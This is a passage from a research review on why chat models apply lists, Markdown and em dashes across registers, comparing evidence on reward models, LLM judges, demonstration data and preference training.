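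Judges also gave reasons for their choices, which GPT-4o sorted into surface-level (such as style, formatting, tone and length) and content-level (such as correctness and relevance). When judges were given the context, the share of surface-level reasons fell by 5 to 7 points. This fits the idea that judges rely on appearance when they don't know what the user needs. But it does not show that they became better at judging register, because a judge who chose an informal answer because the user had asked for one could have cited either its tone or its fit with the context.

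### Rewriting a sentence with and without its context

An earlier experiment is more relevant to register because it concerns the style of single sentences. In *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had two language models rewrite sentences to be more or less formal, less toxic, or more positive or negative, once with the preceding text and once without it. In one exchange, a commenter praised a Bond film but hated its theme song, and someone replied with a joke that ended "For the latter, not the former". Without the first comment, GPT-3.5's formal version of the reply ended "Not you, but someone else", which makes no sense. With the comment, it wrote about the film and the song.

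Human raters, who saw the preceding text, chose the rewrites made with context about half the time for both formality and toxicity. They chose the rewrites made without context about 30 percent of the time for formality and 20 percent for toxicity, and the rest were ties. These differences were significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), and there was no reliable difference for positive and negative sentiment.

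Automatic scores that compared each rewrite with the original sentence alone were higher for the versions that raters liked less. For scores based on shared words, the correlation with the raters' judgements of overall fit was 0.09. It rose to 0.60 when Yerukola and colleagues added the preceding text to the comparison. Which rewrites scored higher could therefore depend on whether the scoring included the context, as expected if this view is right. However, only simple formulas scored the rewrites without the preceding text. Human raters might have noticed that something was missing.

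### When the prompt states the situation

Averaging over hidden situations can't explain Sam's complaint, because Sam asked for formal letters and sometimes also for paragraphs. It also can't explain most of the corpus findings. Dentella and colleagues asked for a college essay, and Nieth and colleagues described the situation of each conversation. When the situation is hidden, a failure to match it isn't strictly register insensitivity, because a competent human writer given only the passport question would also have to guess or ask.

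Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate the two problems mathematically. Suppose that a prompt has one true context, that the reward model in effect assumes some context, and that its error is the difference between the reward gap it gives two answers and the correct gap. They show that

error ≤ error if the context were known + change in the gap from assuming the wrong context

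In the passport example, the correct gap for a letter is −2.2, which is negative because prose should score higher. Suppose a reward model would give −1.0 if the prompt mentioned the letter, but without that information gives 1.4, as if the sender wanted steps. The total error is 3.6, of which 1.2 comes from scoring letters badly and 2.4 from scoring for the wrong situation. Stating the situation in the prompt can remove only the 2.4.

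Even detailed prompts leave some ambiguity. "Write to my landlord about the boiler" identifies the reader but doesn't indicate whether tenant and landlord are on friendly terms. The averaging argument still applies to whatever the prompt leaves out, but it cannot explain bullets in a letter if nearly everyone who asks for such a letter would prefer prose.

### Whether reward models use the context they receive

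Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset to test how well reward models judge answers when given the context. Each prompt has two answers and two contexts, and the better answer in one context is the worse one in the other. For an essay on pineapple pizza, a student in a nutrition class needs the answer about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition needs the one about sales. A reward model that ignores the context prefers the same answer both times, so it gets half the pairs right.

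The context was either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion states which features the answer should have, while a scenario describes the person and the purpose, so the reward model has to infer the features. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM, a reward model | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B as a judge | 92.5 | 81.1 |
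| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral RM after training on such pairs | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| People, on 100 examples | 97 | 95 |

All the untrained judges did at least ten points worse with scenarios. Training on reversed pairs closed most of the gap and raised accuracy from 68 to 79 percent on a dataset from another source. Choosing a register, like judging with a scenario, requires inferring which features suit the situation. But the pizza answers differ mostly in content, so the results may not carry over to style.

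Reward models sometimes fail to follow even a blunt instruction. Pitis and colleagues added a note that good scores should go to bad answers. In 72 percent of cases, UltraRM still gave the higher score to the answer that Chatbot Arena users had chosen. The Mistral model did so in 52 percent of cases after training on reversed pairs. A model that followed the note would have done so in well under half.

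More recent studies have found similar weaknesses. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a profile of the user with about 200 statements about values and four about preferred style. The best judge chose correctly 42 percent of the time without the profile and about 75 percent with it. Accuracy exceeded 99 percent when the profile contained only the relevant statements, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The judges could evidently apply a relevant fact but often failed to find it among irrelevant ones. Without a profile, reward models favoured wordy, confident answers.

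A user's earlier choices could also reveal what they want. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested reward models that receive such choices as part of their input. When they swapped the labels on the earlier answers, so that each user appeared to have the opposite taste, about 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Including the examples greatly improved accuracy in training, so the models did use them, but they mostly did not use the information about which answer the user had preferred. Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that turns each past choice into a small, temporary change to the reward model's weights, which raised accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best earlier methods.

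In Zhou and Li's benchmark, which matches prompts to answers in four styles, the rankings also depended on how a prompt was worded. Across three versions of each prompt with the same meaning, one of the two most accurate judges, a reward model with eight billion parameters, ranked the four answers identically in 58 percent of cases. The other, a language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four answers at once, did so in only 16 percent, so larger models were not necessarily more consistent. Zhou and Li did not train chat models with any of these judges, so the effect on chat models' answers is unknown.

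Chat models also adapt unevenly to stated context. Malaviya and colleagues told GPT-4o one fact at a time about the user or the desired answer, such as "Complete beginner" or "One paragraph", and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well each answer fitted it. The ratings varied most for length, level of detail, gender and age group. GPT-4o's answers were often too simple or too wordy for the stated preference. This result depends on a single LLM judge.

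### What would explain the remaining failures

Some failures occur even when the prompt states the situation, so the argument must also explain why reward models underuse that information. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation. In ordinary preference data, both answers respond to the prompt, so a reward model can learn what preferred answers look like without learning how they relate to the prompt. If the preferred answer is longer in 80 percent of pairs, a model can get 80 percent of the labels right by always choosing the longer answer.

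Their remedy is to add pairs that include answers to other prompts. An answer to the actual prompt always beats an answer to a different one, and two answers to other prompts count as a tie, whatever their length or formatting. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. A chat model trained with it won 52.5 percent of its comparisons on a standard test that adjusts for length, up from 33.5 percent. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) similarly aims to reward answers for matching the intention in the prompt rather than for unrelated features.

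However, a reward model can identify an answer to another prompt by its topic alone. It could pass that test and still give a list about passports the same score whether the user wants instructions or a letter. Pairs where the preference reverses when the situation changes, like those of Pitis and colleagues, are a more direct remedy if the answers differ in register and not just in content.

The more strongly letter-writers prefer prose, the less a reward model has to adjust to the prompt for prose to win in letters. Suppose that 70 percent of prompts now explicitly ask for steps and 30 percent for a letter, with the same preferences as before. A reward model that ignored the difference would score lists 0.36 above prose for every prompt, although the correct gap for letters is −2.20. It would need to move only 14 percent of the way towards the correct value for prose to win in letters.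 If letter-writers preferred prose by only 60 to 40, the pooled gap would be 0.75 and the correct gap −0.41, so it would have to move 65 percent of the way.

A reward model that makes poor use of the prompt could therefore easily lead a chat model to write lists where readers mildly prefer prose. Where readers strongly prefer prose, as most people probably would in a personal letter, lists would appear only if the reward model ignored the situation almost completely or if something else also favoured them, such as a bonus for formatting that applies everywhere or a starting model that hardly ever writes in another style.

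## The view that the habit is formed before any preferences are collected

Preference training can only raise or lower the probability of answers that the starting model already writes. That model got its habits from the text it learned to continue in pretraining and from the demonstrations that taught it to act as an assistant. On this view, the uniform style comes from these two sources, and preference training only strengthens or weakens it.

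A strong starting habit can survive even when raters dislike it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a starting model writes one letter in 1,000 in plain paragraphs and the rest with bullets, and that 60 percent of raters prefer paragraphs. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of paragraphs by about 58, which raises their share to only about 5 percent. Raters would also rarely get to express their preference, because only about two in 1,000 pairs of the model's letters would contain one of each kind.

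If this view is right, a model should already have a strong house style after training on demonstrations alone. The other three explanations work through preference data, so if one of them is the main cause, most of the style should appear during preference training. The developers of a few open models publish a copy of the model from the end of each training stage, called a checkpoint, so researchers can compare the stages.

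### Markdown and dashes in twelve chat models

Pretraining text is a plausible source of the formatting, because large sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow use Markdown. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, argues that developers who select training text for quality also end up selecting for Markdown, although nobody has published a precise figure for Markdown's share of the training text.

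Freeburg asked twelve chat models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, though Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only three. Each model wrote on each of its topics twice, once without further instructions and once with an instruction to write only in flowing paragraphs, with no Markdown. Freeburg then counted em dashes and Markdown features (headings, bullets, numbered lists and bold type). The table gives the rates per 1,000 words.

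| Model | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, prose only | Markdown, no instruction | Markdown, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 | 0 |
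| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction removed all Markdown in eleven models and most of it in the twelfth, so these models could all write an essay in plain paragraphs. They used fairly little Markdown even without the instruction. A title and five section headings would account for the highest rate in the table, and two models used none. The word "essay" may already have discouraged lists.

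Em dashes were more persistent in some models. GPT-4.1 stayed near 9 per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.23 in eight published essays by people. But the human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so human writing can also have a high rate. In a further test of four models, Freeburg added an explicit ban on em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, while DeepSeek V3 used 1.57 per 1,000 words and GPT-4.1 used 3.86. In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 used 6.97 despite the ban, though on only three topics.

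Freeburg proposes that models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that they keep using the em dash when they have to write prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. The data do not establish this. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash isn't part of Markdown's syntax. Across the twelve models, the published rates of dashes and Markdown have a rank correlation of about 0.59, but Claude Opus 4.6 used many dashes and little Markdown. Telling the models to avoid Markdown, without mentioning dashes, reduced dashes by 98 percent in Opus's essays but only 14 percent in GPT-4.1's.

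Freeburg attributes such differences to post-training, which supposedly amplified the habit in some models and suppressed it in others. This account could fit almost any result, and Freeburg concedes it is hard to test. Raters may have liked dashes because they make writing look educated, or models may have learned to use them from nineteenth-century books.

### What base models already do

Freeburg compared ten essays written by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with ten written by the chat version. The base model produced 28 Markdown features and four em dashes in 8,186 words, while the chat model produced five Markdown features and no em dashes in 9,241 words. The base model had therefore learned to use Markdown before post-training, and in this case post-training seems to have reduced its use.

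The size of the reduction is uncertain. The chat model used 0.54 Markdown features per 1,000 words here but 1.91 in the main experiment. With ten essays, one heavily formatted text could account for much of the base model's 28. Because a base model only continues text, some of its Markdown may be formatting typical of web pages where a request for an essay would appear.

But Milička and colleagues found that base models match human registers better than most chat models do. Pretraining can therefore explain why a model is able to write lists, but not why it would put them in a letter.

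Differences between chat models also suggest that shared web text is not the main source of their habits. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had 18 models answer 279 open-ended prompts at least 30 times each, after removing explicit requests about format or style. They recorded how often two answers differed in whether they used any headings or lists.

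| Pairs of answers | Differ on headings | Differ on lists |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Different models, same prompt | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Drawn at random from all models and prompts | 50.7% | 36.8% |

Whether an answer has headings depends mostly on which model wrote it. Models are much more similar in their use of lists, and the similarity depends on the prompt, so they don't use lists indiscriminately. They could still all use a list where most readers would prefer a paragraph.

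### What demonstrations teach

Training on demonstrations makes the example answers as probable as possible. Suppose that 70 percent of the demonstrations for some kind of request use a list, and that the model uses one with probability p. Training then maximises

0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.7. Imitation therefore reproduces the proportions in the data, whereas preference training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. A uniform style at this stage has to come from uniform demonstrations, or from the model extending a common pattern to requests for which it saw few examples. If most demonstrations are explanations and very few are letters, the letters may end up resembling explanations.

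Demonstrations written by another chat model are likely to be uniform. *SCAR* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's answers often share one structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while answers by many different people vary more. GPT-3.5's content also varied less. When asked about sorting algorithms, it consistently gave standard ones such as merge sort and quick sort, while people sometimes chose unusual ones.

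Copied answers also carry over the effects of the other model's preference training. In an earlier invented example, a 60 percent majority of raters' preferences favored lists, and after preference training the model used lists in 94 percent of its answers. A new model that imitated those answers perfectly would also use lists 94 percent of the time, before anyone had collected preferences about its own writing. Raters' preferences would still be the original cause of the habit. So even a strong house style right after training on demonstrations would not rule out the other explanations.

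Base models can also pick up chat models' style if their pretraining text includes chat models' answers. Milička and colleagues suggest that the base model davinci-002 did well partly because it was the last model not trained on text from earlier language models. However, the newer base version of Llama 3.1 did even better overall, so any such exposure can't have done it much harm.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows that the choice of demonstrations can matter a great deal. The paper compares versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. The Think version's demonstrations were about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think checkpoint saved after training on those demonstrations, then learned from another 2.2 million examples from several sources, including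 three GPT models. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped demonstrations and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
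|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think version's loss of diversity came at the demonstration stage, when it learned to imitate two models. The additional demonstrations for the Instruct version restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity, so a habit formed at this stage is at least partly reversible. The two sets of demonstrations also differed in content, so the number of source models may not be the only cause. These figures measure diversity of meaning rather than style, and the variety of wording generally held steady or rose.

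### The same model before and after preference training

Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After training on demonstrations alone, the model wrote four paragraphs with no formatting. After direct preference optimisation, it gave similar information in a longer answer with 13 list items and 15 bold labels, even though the developers had used a version of the method that controls for length.

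This is only one prompt, but Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes the same pattern in Tülu 3 and two sizes of OLMo 2 across 16 prompts. After training on demonstrations, the models tend to answer in a single block of prose, and preference training adds headers and numbered lists. Lambert summarises examples rather than reporting counts, but the pattern is the opposite of what the view predicts for formatting.

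The Tülu 3 example fits the view better on tone, because the answer written before preference training already reads like an encyclopaedia entry. But that tone is reasonable for a definition, so the example can't show whether the model would have used it in a letter.

Qiu and colleagues tracked OLMo 3 and a smaller Tülu 3 model through every stage of training, using 263 prompts. Training on demonstrations gave the two models clearly different habits in several conventions, such as headings, openings like "Sure!" and closings like "I hope this helps". The later stages widened those differences but narrowed the difference in how many list items the models used.

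Demonstrations and preference training can also both reinforce the same habit. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. Of 307 uses by the models, 53 percent were correct but unnecessary, compared with 33 percent in a small sample of human uses. In open models, both stages of training tended to make the phrase more frequent.

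Studies disagree about which training stage has more effect on how predictable or varied a model's stories are. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured how surprising each word was to a different base model. Compared with its base model's stories, Zephyr's were 24.9 percent less surprising after training on demonstrations and 24.0 percent less surprising after preference training, so the whole change came from demonstrations. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, but its stories were only 9.2 percent less surprising than its base model's after demonstrations and 7.0 percent less after preference training.

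*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of likely continuations at each step of a story. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, training on demonstrations lowered it by 42.3 percent and preference training lowered it by 20.5 percent. In the larger model, preference training had the greater effect, lowering it by 25.6 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for demonstrations. If the order can reverse between two sizes of one model, a result from a single model is weak evidence about chat models in general.

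*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their chat versions and concluded that post-training does not make stylistic divergence worse, because no difference was statistically significant. But its measure of divergence rose in three of the four pairs, by 138 to 1,194 percent. If increases that large were not significant, the test was probably too weak to rule out an effect.

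### When different kinds of story become alike

To find out when register insensitivity arises, researchers need to compare several kinds of text at each stage of training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Narrative Flattening*. They had 32-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoints continue stories from *The New Yorker*, from workshop writers responding to prompts, and from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence. The table shows the percentage of sentences that expressed surprise, curiosity or conflict, and the gap between the kinds of story with the highest and lowest percentages.

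| Writer | *The New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.0 | 26.5 | 23.2 | 17.8 |
| Base model | 79.2 | 44.9 | 33.4 | 45.8 |
| After demonstrations | 36.6 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| After preference training | 22.0 | 20.3 | 18.4 | 3.6 |

After training on demonstrations, the gap was still about two-thirds as large as in the human stories. After preference training, it was only a fifth as large, and a final stage of reinforcement learning hardly changed it. On a second measure, how unevenly a story moves between topics, the gap was 0.012 in the human stories, 0.015 after demonstrations and 0.004 after preference training. By both measures, the model's stories still differed by kind after demonstrations and mostly stopped doing so after preference training.

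The base model's figures are less reliable. It received only the beginning of each story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model that instruction too, the stylistic variety across its *New Yorker* continuations fell from 3.0 to 0.7 times the human level. Some of the narrowing that seems to come from demonstrations may therefore come from the instruction. The comparison between demonstrations and preference training avoids this problem because both checkpoints received the same instruction.

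All the texts were short stories, which differ from one another less than letters differ from bug reports, and the emotions in a story are only partly a matter of register. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that preference training only adjusts an existing uniform style. Together with Lambert's examples, it suggests that these models learned some conventions from demonstrations, while preference training added most of the lists and removed most of the differences between kinds of text.

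Most of this evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Tülu models. The companies behind the most widely used chat models do not publish their checkpoints. If they write their demonstrations with earlier chat models that already favour one style, their new models could have a much stronger house style before preference training than Tülu 3 did.

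## Whether people's votes or the reward models favour lists more

Researchers can test whether reward models overvalue structure by giving people and reward models the same counterfactual pairs, each with a structured answer and a plain one. The models should choose the structured answer about as often as people do if they have merely learned what readers like, and more often if they overvalue structure.

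Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran such a test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on five features of chat models' answers: structure, length, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

### Making the pairs by rewriting twice

A language model that turns a paragraph into a list usually makes other changes too, such as fixing an awkward phrase. If researchers compared the list with the original paragraph, they would credit the structure with those improvements. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o answer each question, rewrite its answer to make it "more structured", and then rewrite the result to remove the structure. They compared only the two rewrites.

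The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, because readers could hardly have had a strong preference if both versions had kept the structure. A more serious weakness is that the plain version is always made by removing the structure from a structured answer. This may push both people and models towards the structured version, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of lists.

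The researchers then calculated two figures for each feature:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the majority of three human raters.

They tested four open reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, and three LLM judges. People rated 100 pairs for each feature.

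### People chose the structured answers too

The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5 percent of pairs. Miscalibration for structure, the share of pairs on which the models and the human majority disagreed, was only about 15 percent, the lowest of the five features. For vagueness and jargon it was over 50 percent. Disagreement on 15 percent of pairs can change the overall share by at most 15 points, so the human majority must have chosen the structured answer at least 74 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the human share as equal to the models', so on these questions the reward models did not favour structure more than people did.

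The reward models could have low miscalibration without being able to identify when structure helps. If people and a model each chose the structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on about 19 percent of pairs. A rule that always chose the structured answer would disagree with people on only 10.5 percent, less than the reward models did.

The human share also looks larger because the researchers counted the majority vote of three raters on each pair instead of individual votes. The published agreement rate for structure is 80.7 percent, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds, so the raters were unanimous in only about 42 percent of pairs. If they agreed equally often whichever answer won, a single rater chose the structured version about 74 percent of the time, while the majority of three chose it roughly 90 percent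 of the time.

The raters had also passed a recruitment site's test for AI work, and their instructions were to "pay close attention to the content and formatting". Someone who reads an answer for their own purposes may care less about its layout.

### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was structured, the label favoured it 65.5 percent of the time. The breakdown in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that most of the collection's labels did not come from people, though Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human and suggest that reward models exaggerate a modest human preference.

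| Source | Pairs | How the better answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | scores from ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | people's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | human safety labels and a fixed rule |

In WildGuardMix, a refusal is the preferred answer if the prompt is harmful and the rejected one if the prompt is harmless, so these labels don't reflect how readable an answer is. Only HelpSteer2, with about 9 percent of the pairs, records which answer people found more helpful. The figure of 65.5 percent therefore mostly reflects the preferences of ArmoRM and GPT-4. The reward models were trained on a slightly later version of the dataset, which omits about 5,000 of the Magpie pairs but has nearly the same proportions.

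The collection also contains little personal writing. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics and 14 percent are coding, while 1.3 percent are creative writing and 0.6 percent are editing. The collection therefore gives a reward model few examples in which plain prose is better because its register fits the request.

Even if all the labels were human, a rise from 65.5 to 89.5 percent would not prove exaggeration. Two answers in ordinary preference data differ in many ways, and a better explanation can outweigh a list, but the rewritten pairs differ in little except structure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rater always gives structure a bonus of 0.4 points, and that the answers' other differences shift the comparison by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The structured answer then wins 65.5 percent of the time. If rewriting reduces the standard deviation to 0.32, the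 same bonus wins 89.5 percent of the time.

The human raters' choices in the rewritten pairs were more strongly associated with structure than the training labels were. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is because a feature is easier to notice when nothing else differs.

The evidence that reward models overvalue a feature is much stronger for other features, such as length and jargon, than for lists. Reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7 percent. For jargon, the shares were 47.5 percent for reward models and 20.9 percent for people.

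### Retraining with counterexamples

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and left the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, along with 250 ordinary examples for structure and for jargon.

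Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals for miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
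| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The improvement came almost entirely from vagueness and jargon. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, though that could be due to chance. A rise is plausible because the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did before the retraining, and less often than people afterward. The structured answer lost in every added pair, so the pairs could lower the score of lists in general but could not train a reward model to distinguish appropriate lists from inappropriate ones.

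These reward models date from 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that their successors, trained on 26 million curated pairs, resist style biases. However, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that one of those successors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested.

### LLM judges and Markdown

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a larger gap, this time between people and LLM judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Five LLM judges compared each pair in both orders. Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of the pairs, with the Markdown displayed as formatting.

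The two annotators chose the Markdown version in 57 percent of pairs. Four models chose it more often in the same pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90, Claude Sonnet 4 in 83 and Llama 3.3 in 73. GPT-4o chose it in 53 percent. Llama also rated nearly a quarter of the pairs as ties, an option the annotators never used. Excluding those ties, it chose the Markdown version about 96 percent of the time.

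The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only two annotators. One chose Markdown 63 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and they agreed on 53 percent of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik discarded the votes of a third annotator, who had picked the first answer every time. The published margin of error, 13 points either way, accounts for chance in these verdicts but not for how two other people would have voted.

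Still, about 57 percent is far below the roughly 90 percent of pairs in which Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters favoured structure. Part of the gap comes from how the votes were counted, since their individual raters chose the structured version only about 74 percent of the time. Soumik's plain versions, unlike theirs, were also not made by turning a list into plain text. And a fifth of Soumik's questions asked for creative writing, while Bharadwaj and colleagues used no creative writing requests when testing structure.

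The judges' preference between Markdown and prose depends heavily on the subject. In the next table, each score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 1 means Markdown always won and 0 means no preference.

| Kind of request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
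| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

The five judges' average score is 0.76 for factual questions and 0.06 for creative writing. Each cell comes from only ten pairs, but the pattern suggests that the judges don't give Markdown a fixed bonus large enough to win on every kind of request. The scores don't show whether the judges' preference is too strong for any one kind of request, because Soumik doesn't report the human verdicts by subject.

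### When a judge agrees with the majority too often

A judge's share can also differ from people's share even when the judge is right about what most readers prefer. If 57 percent of people would choose Markdown in each of Soumik's pairs, a judge that always predicted the majority correctly would choose Markdown 100 percent of the time.

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge can over-reward Markdown even if the judge correctly identifies the format most people prefer. If 57 percent of the human labels favour Markdown, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.28. If a judge supplies the labels and chooses Markdown 97 percent of the time, the gap is about 3.5. With β at 1, training would move a chat model that used Markdown half the time to using it 57 percent of the time in the first case and 97 percent in the second.

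LLM judges can also exaggerate a mild human preference when they compare fiction, even when the result has nothing to do with lists. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. People preferred the reasoning models' stories in 58 percent of their votes on separate qualities such as engagement, while five versions of an LLM judge preferred them in 87 to 99 percent of decided comparisons. The judge also gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences.

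*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 study, used cases in which people and LLM judges disagreed to identify features that sway the judges. It then changed those features in cases where people and the judges had agreed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the judges' verdicts 28.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 15.4 percent for a professional tone and 7.9 percent for narrative structure.

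GPT-4o, which had almost no overall preference for Markdown in Soumik's test, reversed its verdict in 39.4 percent of the list cases. An answer's comprehensiveness may matter more here than its list format, since changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict almost as often, in 36.6 percent of cases. A reversal is an error only if people would have kept their original choice after seeing the rewritten answer.

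### Judges that prefer their own answers

LLM judges may also favour lists because they use lists in their own answers. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, a September 2026 post, Arena reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answers in 40 percent of comparisons, for example, the model would choose them in 68 percent.

A model that prefers its own answers when judging is not necessarily biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that stronger models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They add that earlier studies mostly used subjective tasks, which made it hard to tell whether this was the reason. Comparing the judges with human voters, as Arena did, partly deals with this problem, although the voters may have missed errors that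 a judge caught.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a flaw in common tests inflates measured self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it, which looks like self-preference when the wrong answer is its own. Once they corrected for this, only 51 percent of the initial findings remained statistically significant.

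Self-preference cannot directly explain the results on structure and Markdown, because one model wrote both versions in every pair. It could still strengthen a house style in training. If a developer's judge writes in lists and favours answers like its own, the labels will favour lists even where the developer's users have no preference.

### Testing the same pairs in several registers

The evidence so far comes mostly from requests that suit a list. To test structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena that ended in a question mark, such as "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", which a list can sensibly answer. They also had GPT-4o label whether requests in the training data called for a list, but their 65.5 percent figure combines requests that did with requests that didn't. People and reward models may therefore agree about lists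 in answers to questions like the one about exercise and still disagree about lists in letters.

A better experiment would keep the two answers fixed and change the situation. The passport answer could be written once as a list and once as a good paragraph, and both versions paired with prompts from someone who wants steps to follow, someone writing to a grandparent and someone who will read the text aloud. People would judge each version where they would use it, for instance in an email program instead of a chat window. Reward models would score the same pairs. The researchers would need about 400 pairs in each situation to reliably detect a ten-point difference between people and models. They should report individual votes as well as majorities.

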